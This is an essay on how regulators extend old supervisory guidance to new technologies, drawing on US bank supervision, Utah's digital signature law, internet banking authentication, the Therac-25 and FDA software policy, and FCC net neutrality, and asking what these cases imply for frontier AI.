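# Extending old supervisory guidance to new technologies: the track record and what it implies for frontier AI

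## What supervisory guidance is and how it is extended to new technology

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published statement of the practices it considers sound. Unlike a statute or a formal rule, it does not bind anyone by itself. Bank regulators issue a great deal of it, on subjects from lending to computer security.

When a new technology reaches a supervised industry, regulators can write new rules for it or extend the guidance they already have. Extending guidance means applying what they wrote for one technology or activity to another, by analogy, broad wording or a letter of clarification. Financial regulators have done this, to different degrees, with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), algorithmic trading, cloud computing, crypto-assets and banks' own use of AI. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable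 general-purpose AI models at a given time. Finance has a long record of how this choice has turned out, and the process is easiest to see in US bank supervision, where the agencies publish much of their reasoning.

### From statute to examiner

Three federal agencies do most bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are its members, as well as the holding companies that own banks.

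Their authority has levels, with statute at the top, as the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" shows. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies power to order a bank to stop any such practice, but did not define the term. Courts mostly borrowed the definition that John Horne, then chair of the board that oversaw savings institutions, had given Congress. He said it meant conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could, if it continued, bring abnormal risk or loss.

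Binding rules rank below statutes. An agency adopts a rule after publishing a proposal and taking public comments, and a bank that breaks the rule breaks the law. Guidance ranks below rules. Congress exempted general statements of policy from the comment procedure, so an agency can issue guidance quickly, as a bulletin, advisory, policy statement or list of questions and answers.

At the lowest level, an examiner criticises a single bank. The formal version is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which goes to the bank's board of directors and calls for correction. MRAs are older than the 1966 power. The OCC's 1951 instructions to its examiners already described them as one of the most important parts of an examination report. If the problem is grave enough, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, impose a fine or, in the extreme case, end the bank's deposit insurance.

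### The legal force of guidance

In September 2018 the three agencies and two others issued a joint statement on the purpose of guidance. The Federal Reserve, in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), described the statement as a restatement of existing law, under which guidance creates no enforceable obligations and examiners do not criticise a bank for "violating" it. Because the statement could not bind later officials, two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned for a rule within two months. Each agency adopted one in early 2021, and the Federal Reserve's version granted much of the petition, according to *Fed Issues Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (ABA Banking Journal, 2021).

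Under the 2021 rules, matters requiring attention (MRAs) count as criticism, so an examiner may not base one on a bank's failure to follow guidance. But examiners may still cite guidance, in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct. One commenter objected that "human beings" would struggle to tell a criticism based on guidance from one that merely refers to it. The Federal Reserve rejected the point, but the commenter seems to be right. An examiner who thinks a bank's controls are poor has to say what good ones look like, and the guidance is the most convenient description. The Federal Reserve also refused to treat banks that follow the examples in guidance as safe from criticism.

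### Why banks follow it anyway

One reason is that supervisors give each bank confidential ratings of its condition and management, which draw on examination results and MRAs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. A commenter on the 2021 rule complained that the Federal Reserve also considered past criticisms when banks applied to expand.

Supervisory criticism is also expensive for banks. In a joint rule in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and the FDIC counted the costs of an MRA as including the time of staff, managers and directors, and consultants who charge between $300 and $1,200 an hour at the leading firms. A bank will usually follow a bulletin if doing so avoids these costs.

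Banks have a further reason to follow guidance because the agencies judge them against "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" but have declined to publish a list of those standards. Published guidance is the closest thing banks have to such a list. Many banks also ask for guidance because they want to know what examiners think before an examination. Nobody outside the agencies can count how often a bank changes course because of a letter, since exchanges between examiners and banks are confidential. One supporter of the 2026 rule objected to this confidentiality, complaining that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private supervision, one bank at a time.

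### The 2026 limits on formal criticism

The 2018 petition also asked the agencies to limit MRAs to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies refused in 2021, saying examiners should catch deficient practices before they become violations or unsafe. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC partly granted the request in a joint rule, which took effect on November 2. The rule gives "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding definition in a regulation, sixty years after the statute, and sets a separate test for MRAs.

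Both tests start from conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. For an unsafe or unsound practice, the conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For an MRA, the agency need only reasonably expect that harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A violation of banking law can also support an MRA. Harm to financial condition means harm to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors also rate banks on management, but this definition leaves it out.

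Anything below the bar becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it or show it to its directors, and examiners may not turn it into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it over several examinations in a row. The agencies can still use the facts behind an observation to support a rating, so banks still face some of the old pressure to act.

Opponents argued that regulators who wait until harm is likely act too late, and that the 2008 crisis had shown how far rules lag behind banks' products. The agencies responded by citing Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors pulled out their money. They wrote in the Federal Register that throughout 2022, supervisors could have found a steep rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA to a bank exposed to it. The example is fair, but rising interest rates are among the most familiar risks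 in banking, with decades of data behind them. The agencies also said that speculative concerns about future harm should not support an MRA, and most concerns about harm from a new technology start out speculative.

Several commenters asked how "generally accepted standards" would apply to emerging risks and novel activities. The agencies left the matter to examiners' judgment, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". But a technology in its first years has no generally accepted standards of its own. An examiner must either borrow them from an older technology, which is itself a form of extension, or conclude that the bank had no standard to depart from.

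The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told the Federal Reserve's staff to issue an MRA on safety grounds only where a deficiency would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or had already done significant harm. For enforcement actions, the standard is "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". They also told staff to escalate any issue that may pose a material financial risk and that existing supervisory tools do not sufficiently address, which is the most likely route for concerns about new technology. A memo is easier to change than a rule, and their April memo replaced one from October 2025. The Federal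 Reserve issued a further *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) in September.

Examiners should issue fewer criticisms as a result, and the OCC expects this. American Banker reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that Federal Reserve supervisors had already closed or downgraded "a number of" matters requiring attention (MRAs) to fit the new principles. The OCC (2026) has published its MRA manual for the first time. It has also proposed issuing MRAs for violations of law only when they are "substantive" and handling "technical" violations separately. The legal status of guidance has not changed, but examiners have fewer ways to press banks to follow it.

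### How agencies extend guidance

The simplest method is to write guidance broadly from the start. Guidance that asks a bank's directors to set limits on all risk-taking already covers products that do not yet exist. Congress did the same with "unsafe or unsound practice". A federal appeals court held in 1978 that Congress meant to leave the "progressive definition" of such practices to the regulators. In 2026 the OCC and the FDIC could discuss, under that phrase, which dates from 1966, whether a bank that runs unsupported operating systems and neglects software patches is exposing itself to ransomware.

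An agency can also redefine the scope of a text it already has. One OCC regulation listed the criteria for deciding whether an electronic activity belonged to the business of banking, and the agency had long applied the same criteria to activities of every kind. *Activities and Operations of National Banks and Federal Savings Associations* (2020) deleted the word "electronic" and moved the text to the front of the OCC's rules on bank powers. Redefinition can also lighten expectations. In 2026, for example, the OCC updated its guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from a quantitative model that is wrong or wrongly used) to fit expectations to a bank's size and complexity.

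In a question-and-answer document, an agency explains how its existing guidance applies to a new practice, usually after banks have asked, and leaves the original text unchanged. This is quick and takes little effort. It also keeps the discussion within the older document's categories, since each answer has to start from them.

A regulator uses an interpretive letter to say whether existing law allows a given activity, often because one bank wants to begin it. Guidance then describes how to carry out the activity. The Federal Reserve separates interpretation, which resolves an ambiguity in the law, from guidance, which tells the public how an agency means to use its discretion. Its 2021 rule covers only guidance.

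Such letters also accumulate. The OCC has long let national banks act as "finders", bringing buyers and sellers together for a fee, and said so in letters from 1992 and 1998, among others. It later wrote the substance of those letters into a rule, and a further rule confirmed that banks may do the same electronically. The letters also carried conditions. One from 1990 advised that a finder's fee should be high enough to attract referrals but not so high that it looked like a share of the profits. The OCC used letters in the same way for derivatives, where much more was at stake.

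### The four-factor test

The regulation that lost the word "electronic" is now 12 CFR 7.1000. The National Bank Act names some activities that national banks may carry on, and the Supreme Court held in 1995 that the business of banking is wider than that list. For an activity that no statute names, the OCC considers four factors:

1. whether the activity is the functional equivalent of a recognised banking activity, or a logical outgrowth of one;
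2. whether it strengthens the bank by benefiting its customers or its business;
3. whether its risks are similar in nature to those that banks already bear;
4. whether the law allows state-chartered banks to engage in it.

The OCC weighs each factor according to the facts of the case. The first and third factors make analogy part of the legal test, so a bank that wants to do something new does best to describe it as something old. The third factor concerns the nature of a risk, and its wording does not cover how large the risk is, how fast it can move or what happens when many banks take it on at once. A lawyer can honestly satisfy it by breaking a new product into familiar parts and showing that banks already manage each one.

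### Risk class, perimeter and systemic risk

Those familiar parts are risk classes, the kinds of risk that supervisors name, measure and assign to someone, such as credit, market, liquidity or operational risk. When a borrower stops paying, for example, the bank's credit officers answer for the loss as credit risk. Officials draw up the classes and can remove them. In June 2026, the bank regulators deleted the term "reputation risk" from several joint documents, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026).

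A regulator's perimeter is the set of firms and activities it has legal authority over. A hedge fund that trades the same derivatives as a national bank is outside the OCC's perimeter.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and stops the wider system from working. If one large bank fails to pay its lenders, and they in turn cannot pay theirs, sound firms can fail too. The OCC and the FDIC treat systemic risk as separate from the safety and soundness of a single bank, and they left it out of their 2026 rule. One commenter had pointed out that a large bank can cause or pass on a problem without suffering much itself. Under the new test, an examiner would have trouble issuing an MRA for such a problem, even if it plainly endangered others.

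### Recognition and response

People who complain that regulators were slow with a new technology often confuse when officials recognised the risk with when anyone acted on it. Recognition here means the first official statement that a technology poses a risk that existing risk classes or mandates do not cover. Response means the adoption of a binding rule aimed at that risk.

Years can pass between officials recognizing a problem and issuing a rule, for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it. The agencies' 2018 statement restated law they already accepted, yet the Federal Reserve took more than two and a half years to turn it into a rule. A late rule is therefore weak evidence that officials recognized the problem late, since they may have lacked the authority, the votes or the time to act sooner. Evidence of recognition may appear in a speech, a report or a letter to banks, while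 a federal rule has a publication date in the Federal Register.

An agency can extend old guidance to a new technology without saying that the risk is new. The extension may be useful, but it does not bind anyone.

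## The view that existing guidance should be extended first

Many bank supervisors and lawyers think regulators should apply existing guidance to a new technology first, and write new rules only once that guidance has clearly failed. The most obvious attraction is speed. A bank already has to satisfy its supervisor about lending, outside vendors and quantitative models, so an examiner can ask about a new tool at the next examination. A legislature may take years to pass a law, and the technology may have changed by then.

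Examiners also already know the relevant controls. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that US bank supervisors were judging banks' use of AI under existing frameworks for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection, without writing rules for AI. Their central concern was that an AI system might do or access more than it should, and bank examiners have long checked limits on who can access which data. The frameworks for models and vendors are worded broadly enough to apply to new software. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, both have the same three stages: testing before use, monitoring during use and a plan for when things go wrong.

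Patrick Harker, a Wharton School professor who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, applies this view to AI in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026). He argues that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules on banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have tools to make sure the systems operate safely. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

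Federal examiners have less guidance to rely on. The OCC noted that the April 2026 model risk guidance did not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Quartz (2026). Examiners can still ask a bank about an AI agent, but they cannot cite that guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

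### The law of the horse

The best-known argument for applying old law to new technology comes from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge. At a symposium on the law of cyberspace, he doubted that there should be such a law (*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook 1996). He recalled that a former dean of his law school had been proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would miss the principles of contract and tort that decide them. Easterbrook's advice for the internet was to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks".

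Easterbrook's main reason was that people knew too little about the new technology. He expected whatever he knew about computer networks to be outdated in five years, "if not five months", and thought lawmakers were most likely to make mistakes when technology was "galloping forward". Even the law on photocopying was unsettled. Nobody could say how many journal articles a researcher could legally copy, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on a case about it. Computers made copying cheaper still, but he thought this might justify more prosecutors, not different law.

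Easterbrook's argument supports bank supervisors less than it first appears to. He admitted that nobody knew whether existing law was any good. His first choice was to do nothing and let people make their own arrangements, and his second was to carry on as before. He wanted clearer rules, whereas supervisors value guidance partly because it is broad. He was also willing to fill gaps in the law, and proposed creating property rights in internet domain names and selling them at auction.

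Another part of his argument does favour guidance. Because lawmakers were likely to get things wrong, he wanted their first decisions to be easy to reverse, and an agency can replace a bulletin more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) summed up Easterbrook's message to the specialists at the symposium as "Go home". Lessig thought they should stay, because working through the particular problems of cyberspace could teach lawyers something general about regulation.

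### Informal pressure while the facts are unclear

In *Agency Threats*, Tim Wu (2011), a law professor at Columbia, argued that officials who want to act before they know enough to write a rule can sensibly threaten an industry, for example with a warning letter, instead of making law. He thought threats were best justified under "high uncertainty", such as the period after someone invents a technology or business model, and much harder to justify in a settled industry.

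Informal pressure should therefore give way to firmer measures as the industry settles. Wu's argument also supports informality more than extending old guidance, since an agency could follow his advice by writing a new advisory for each technology. An agency that extends old guidance must also believe that the old text fits the new technology.

Brito (2014) described the agency threats Wu discussed as "completely unenforceable" and noted that agencies often use guidance and other informal statements to avoid review by the executive branch. Nathan Cortez, another legal scholar, argued in reply to Wu that agencies that start informally may never adopt firmer measures.

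### Same activity, same risk, same regulation

Regulators often summarize the case for extension as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". Under this principle, a firm's obligations depend on what it does and the risks involved, whatever technology it uses. A company that takes deposits through an app should face the same requirements as one that takes them at a counter. Otherwise firms could escape supervision by calling themselves new, and customers would move to the firms with the lightest rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, built its 2023 framework for crypto-assets on this principle.

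Banks like the principle because they already pay for supervision. In a letter to the White House, the Bank Policy Institute asked for "comparative parity for banks and nonbank innovators". The letter, which appears in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, also asked regulators to modernise their "legacy model risk frameworks". Equal treatment can therefore mean lighter expectations for banks as well as heavier ones for their rivals.

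Extending guidance cannot ensure equal treatment by itself, because it does not reach rivals outside the regulator's legal authority. A legislature usually has to change the law to bring them in.

### Utah's digital signature law

Supporters of extension can point to an early law written for one technology, digital signatures, that went badly. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps one private and uses it to compute a code from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the private key and that nobody has altered the document since. The reader still needs to know whose key it is, so a trusted third party, called a certification authority, vouches for the signer's identity.

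Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on March 9, 1995. The act gave digital signatures legal status and set up a system of certification authorities and online databases to support them, as Bradford Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities* describes. Oregon, Washington, Chile and Germany were among the governments that used the act as a blueprint, according to the Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*.

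Few people used the system. Utah's first licensed certification authority did not start work until November 19, 1997, according to Jueneman (1997), in *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*. Congress took a different approach in 2000 with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, which barred anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because the signature was electronic. The Act also bars states that write their own rules on electronic signatures from giving greater legal status to a specific technology. Utah adopted its own technology-neutral law that year, and the Utah Code's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000) now provides that where a law requires a signature, "an electronic signature satisfies the law".

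By December 2005 a state senator was planning to repeal the 1995 Act. Phil Windley, in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), thought the repeal was fine because nobody was using the Act. The governor signed the repeal on March 10, 2006, eleven years after the original. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections of the state code and amended twelve more, including provisions on notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the technology's failure to catch on in Utah and to the conflict with the neutral laws of 2000.

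The technology was sound, and web browsers now use the same method to check the identity of websites, but Utah's legislators misjudged who would want to use it, and how. Their failure is evidence against writing one technology into law, which is a narrower conclusion than "extend first". It is not evidence against writing new law, because the federal law was also a new statute, passed in response to a new technology. In that statute, Congress itself extended existing law by making courts treat electronic contracts like paper ones.

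Neutrality also had a drawback. A representative of Digital Signature Trust told BizWest (2000) that under the federal Act an electronic signature "can be anything", even pressing nine on a phone. The company sold a more secure product, so it had reason to complain, but the point was correct. Congress had left open how carefully a business should check who was signing. Supervisors answered a similar question for banks with guidance.

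### Passwords and internet banking

The OCC's 1999 handbook for examiners on internet banking sorted the risks into the same nine classes that the OCC used for all banking, including credit, liquidity, compliance and reputation. In 2001 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the federal regulators of banks and credit unions set common standards, published guidance on how to check customers' identity online. The Council replaced that guidance in October 2005 with *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*. The regulators now considered a password alone inadequate for high-risk transactions, such as moving money to someone else's account. They expected banks to comply by the end of 2006 and let each bank choose its method.

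This is close to what supporters of extension promise. Within about fourteen months, regulators pushed banks across the country to improve a basic control, without waiting for Congress or naming a technology that might soon be obsolete.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Many banks added only "challenge questions", such as a mother's maiden name, and criminals used malicious software to record the answers. David Nelson, an examination specialist at the FDIC, estimated in 2010 that online banking fraud involving electronic transfers had been rising since 2007 and had passed $120 million in the third quarter of 2009. In May 2009 thieves took more than $500,000 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, and its bank recovered only part of the money. In 2012 a federal appeals court, drawing on the 2005 guidance, held that the bank's security procedures had not been commercially reasonable.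 Regulators had already told banks, in a 2011 supplement, not to rely on simple challenge questions. In 2021 they replaced both documents with guidance that also covers employees, vendors and automated connections between systems.

The 2009 figure doesn't show whether the guidance worked, because online banking was growing quickly and nobody knows how much criminals would have stolen without the guidance. The regulators noticed the problem and revised their expectations, but this took them more than four years from the 2006 deadline. Their case was also an easy one, because impersonating a customer to steal money is an old crime, the losses were visible and fell on identifiable people, and the regulators already had authority over the banks.

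### Whether the risk is really the same

The slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" rests on the assumption that a new product that does the job of an old one also carries the same risks, which is often disputed when a technology is new. It is easy to see that the product does the same job, but much harder to know whether it can go wrong in the same ways. An official who extends the old guidance is in effect assuming that it can.

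The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) calls this kind of mistake a "category error". A bank can treat AI as a model, as software or as a third-party service, and each description is partly right. The Centre warns that if supervisors think AI is "close enough" to fit one of the existing frameworks, the resulting blind spots could grow over time and end in destabilising surprises.

American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI* reports a 2024 warning from Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. He said that if many firms rely on a handful of generative AI models that act quickly without a human in the loop, the firms may all move the same way at once and destabilise the market. Each firm could still pass a review of its own model. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in another speech that it made less sense to regulate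 AI as a category. But after taking over Barr's post, she asked in a May 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI.

Easterbrook thought cheaper photocopying did not call for different law, because only the cost had changed. If a technology makes a familiar activity somewhat cheaper or faster, old guidance will probably still work. But a large enough change in cost or speed can create a new problem, and supervisors cannot tell from the old guidance when that has happened.

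Supporters can reply that new rules also rest on an assumption, that officials understand what is new. If they do not, extending old guidance at least gets examiners inside the banks, where they can find out, and a wrong bulletin is easy to correct. This is a good reply if the agency keeps checking whether the guidance fits, but extending the guidance does not oblige it to check.

### What the view predicts

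If the view is right, guidance should usually have reached each new technology well before any binding rule, and the rules that followed should mostly have repeated it. The cases from finance also allow more specific predictions:

- Derivatives: in 1994 the OCC described their risks as familiar ones. Large losses should then have come from ordinary credit and market risk, at firms that ignored controls their supervisors had already recommended. The prediction fails if the worst damage spread between firms in ways that no single firm's controls could catch.
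- Algorithmic trading: testing and trading limits at each firm should have been enough to prevent the worst market disruptions.
- Cloud computing: the United States, which extended its guidance, should have had no more trouble than Europe and Britain, which wrote new law. The new laws should also have added little that the guidance did not already cover.
- Crypto-assets: officials should have been able to settle most disputes with existing categories, and firms should have failed for old reasons such as fraud and runs.
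- Banks' use of AI: the guidance on model risk should have needed only modest changes to cover each new kind of AI. The agencies' decision in 2026 to leave generative and agentic AI out of it already counts against this prediction, though they could still bring those systems in without writing a new rule.

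## The view that extending guidance delays recognition of new risks

Critics of extension worry that old guidance may fit a new technology badly without anyone noticing. They argue that a complete lack of guidance is obvious, but once an agency announces that its existing guidance applies, officials have less reason to look for risks outside it. The critics' best-documented evidence comes from medical software and internet access, though their reasoning also applies to banks.

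### How old categories can hide new risks

Regulators collect data under the headings they already have. If a new technology causes harm in an unfamiliar way, reports of the harm end up scattered among those headings, or nobody files them. In February 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed reports of 260 malfunctions in health information technology, with 44 injuries and six deaths. *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) argues that the true numbers were surely higher, because these reports were voluntary and manufacturers often fail to file even the mandatory ones.

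The case for new rules also weakens when old guidance appears to cover a technology. Cristie Ford argues in *Sedimentary Innovation* that people demand more regulation of things that seem new than of things that look like extensions of familiar ones. An agency that applies old guidance to a technology makes it look familiar, and legislators can assume that the agency is already overseeing it.

Risks that arise between firms are especially easy to miss, because guidance usually tells each firm how to manage its own affairs. Ford describes how other investors copied the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, until their overlapping positions made the whole market less stable. An examiner who checked one firm's controls would not have seen how many others held the same positions. Risks that arise between laws are also easy to miss. Before the 2008 crisis,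 US capital rules favoured top-rated mortgage securities over ordinary loans, and a 2005 change in bankruptcy law encouraged short-term borrowing against mortgages. Both helped inflate the housing market, though neither was mainly about housing.

Firms also come to rely on the old interpretation and design products around it, so changing it penalises companies that did as the regulator asked. In 2005 the FDA withdrew a draft policy on software that had never been binding, but lawyers kept using it to advise clients because they had little else to use.

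### Changes too small to notice

Ford worries most about change that arrives in small steps. She calls it "sedimentary innovation", because each layer is unremarkable but the layers eventually bury the structures that regulators built. Her clearest example is crude oil shipments by rail in Canada. Freight trains and crude oil were both familiar, but the shipments grew from 500 carloads in 2009 to an estimated 140,000 in 2013. In July 2013, an unattended train carrying 72 cars of crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people.

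People are bad at noticing gradual change, and regulators also find it hard to justify acting on it. A regulator who wants to step in must show that the risk is now too high and explain why it was acceptable yesterday. If almost nothing has changed since then, it is easier to wait. The problem is worse at agencies that send their staff to the highest risks, since a collection of small risks may never get their attention. Ford draws on the law professor Saule Omarova, who argues that the OCC widened the business of banking in similarly small steps.

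Ford's argument applies to all regulators, and she thinks detailed rules fall out of date even faster than flexible guidance. Extending old guidance adds a further difficulty, because officials compare each new product with the last one they accepted. Ford also warns that disasters look more predictable afterwards than they were. The same caution applies to her own examples, since nobody collects the cases in which small steps did not lead to disaster.

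### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was the first radiation therapy machine for cancer that relied mainly on software for control. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, trusted the software enough to remove the hardware safeguards of earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal, in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

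Some patients received up to 100 times the prescribed dose. The machine displayed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54", which the manuals did not explain, and failed so often that operators learned to ignore the warnings. When patients complained of burns, hospital staff and the manufacturer often refused to believe them. The manufacturer's first safety review had not covered the software.

The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market through its 510(k) procedure, under which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The OCC similarly asks whether an activity is the functional equivalent of an established one. The Therac-25 did the same job as older machines but lacked their safeguards, so a software error could kill a patient. A regulator who asked only what the machine was for would have missed this danger.

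The FDA investigated and required corrections, but the manufacturer did not finish them until after a recall two years later. At the time the agency could request a recall but not order one. Cortez notes that observers considered its response impressive for an agency with no policy on software.

### The FDA's draft policy

In 1986 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, promised the "least regulation" of software that public health and safety would allow. The agency published a draft policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The policy treated some free-standing medical programs as "devices", a term Congress had defined in 1976, before most doctors used computers. But it exempted programs that left time for "competent human intervention", meaning a doctor or nurse could check the result before it affected a patient. This was a weak safeguard, given that operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy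 machine, had sat at the controls and trusted the machine.

Vincent Brannigan, then a professor at the University of Maryland, told Congress in 1986 that FDA officials treated software as "some kind of new bedpan". He thought they were fitting it in with the other products they regulated to avoid creating a separate programme. Kim (2026) recounts the testimony in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* and largely agrees with it. Brannigan accepted that software inside a machine was part of a device, but he did not accept that the legal definition of a device covered programs that only advised doctors.

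The FDA never finalized the draft policy. MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track* describes the agency's plan in the 1990s for a new scheme that matched requirements to risk, but no general policy followed. After withdrawing the draft in 2005, the agency explained that medical software had become too varied and complex for a single policy. It therefore gave less general guidance just as software was becoming more important. It did write some binding rules, including a 1996 regulation on how companies design and manufacture devices, which also applied to software, and a 2011 rule on simple systems that store or transfer data.

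The FDA issued another guidance document in 2005, on what companies should submit when they seek clearance for software, and did not propose a replacement until 2021. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that the agency had stopped following the 2005 text, so it was as if companies had been "operating without guidance".

Accidents continued, and The New York Times found 621 radiation mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008, including 284 in which the beam missed all or part of its target or hit the wrong part of the body. At one Manhattan hospital, software crashed repeatedly and lost the settings that shaped the beam, and a patient received fatal doses on three consecutive days. Cortez sees a repeat of the Therac-25 accidents. The resemblance is strong, but the Times count mixes software faults with staff errors, and it does not show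 how many accidents a stricter policy would have prevented. Fu's *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* reports 537 recalls that stemmed from software, which is a more direct measure.

The FDA knew by 1987 that software could kill patients, but it took far longer to accept that its way of reviewing devices suited software badly. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes how the agency began testing alternatives in the late 2010s. In one pilot, it reviewed the software company instead of each product. When the agency closed the pilot in 2022, it concluded that such an approach would need new legislation. By the strict definition of recognition, the delay may have lasted about thirty years.

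### Decision-support software and medical AI

Congress acted before the FDA finished its experiments. The 21st Century Cures Act, signed on December 13, 2016, removed some software from the FDA's authority, including certain programs that help doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. FDLI's *Digital Health* (2018) describes these provisions as among the most intensely negotiated in the Act. To be exempt, such a program must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation, a condition close to the "competent human intervention" of 1987. The FDA kept its authority over software that analyses medical images, as *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) notes.

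The FDA then used guidance again to explain the boundary. The final version, issued in September 2022, treated as devices many programs that give a doctor a single recommendation rather than a list of options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this, saying it would not enforce device requirements against such programs where only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Nearly forty years after the first draft, the line between advice and device still depends largely on non-binding guidance.

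The FDA uses the 510(k) procedure for AI. Kim counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the agency has allowed onto the market, 96% of them as substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Kim considers this a category error, because an AI model's behaviour depends on statistical patterns in data, not on a design that an engineer can inspect. He suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new centre for it. The 96% figure shows how far the FDA has extended the old procedure, not how many of the products are unsafe. Kim also credits the agency with writing much guidance specifically about AI.

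### The comparison with the FCC

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, compares the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies. Both agencies faced a technology in their field that did not fit their existing rules, and both began with the kind of informal threats that Wu recommended. The FCC soon turned its threats into binding rules and enforced them. The FDA did not, and Cortez argues that its threats became "stale and counterproductive". He thinks a cautious start can leave weak arrangements entrenched, usually until a tragedy or other massive failure revives interest in regulation.

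The FCC's threats concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. The agency set out its position in a 2005 policy statement. In 2007 the Associated Press and others showed that the cable company Comcast was intermittently blocking BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Comcast eventually admitted this and agreed to stop (Ruane, 2009, *Net Neutrality*). The FCC ruled against the company in 2008, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in April 2010 because the agency had not shown that it had the authority. In December 2010 the FCC adopted binding rules.

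The FCC therefore took about five years to move from a statement to a rule, while the FDA never wrote a comprehensive rule for software. But a court had forced the FCC to act by showing that it could not enforce its informal principles. The FDA lost no comparable case, and companies that needed its clearance had good reason not to sue it.

A court struck down the main provisions of the FCC's rules in January 2014, and the FCC replaced them in 2015 by reclassifying internet providers as telecommunications services. It repealed the new rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024 (Washington Examiner, 2025). On January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*, another appeals court held that internet providers offer only an "information service" and that the FCC therefore lacked the authority it claimed. The agency now generally has no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to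 Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

Most of this happened after Cortez wrote, and it badly weakens his example of success. The FCC spent two decades on the problem and ended up without a rule, while the FDA still supervises a large part of medical software. The FCC's approach did at least settle who had authority, because companies could challenge its rules in court. Congress gave no clear answer to Brannigan's question about free-standing software for thirty years.

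### How much the comparison proves

Two agencies are too few to separate the effect of informal guidance from the other differences between them. The FDA can keep many products off the market until it has reviewed them, so even without a software policy it had some control over a radiation machine. The FCC had no such power over internet providers and had to argue about which part of an old statute covered them. The FCC's critics were also few, large and well funded, while medical software came from many companies.

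Statutes also become outdated. *Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker 2020) examines the problems that arise when agencies keep using broad powers that Congress granted long ago. The definition of a device in the 1976 law caused much of the FDA's difficulty, and a binding FDA rule based on the same definition might have made the problem harder to fix.

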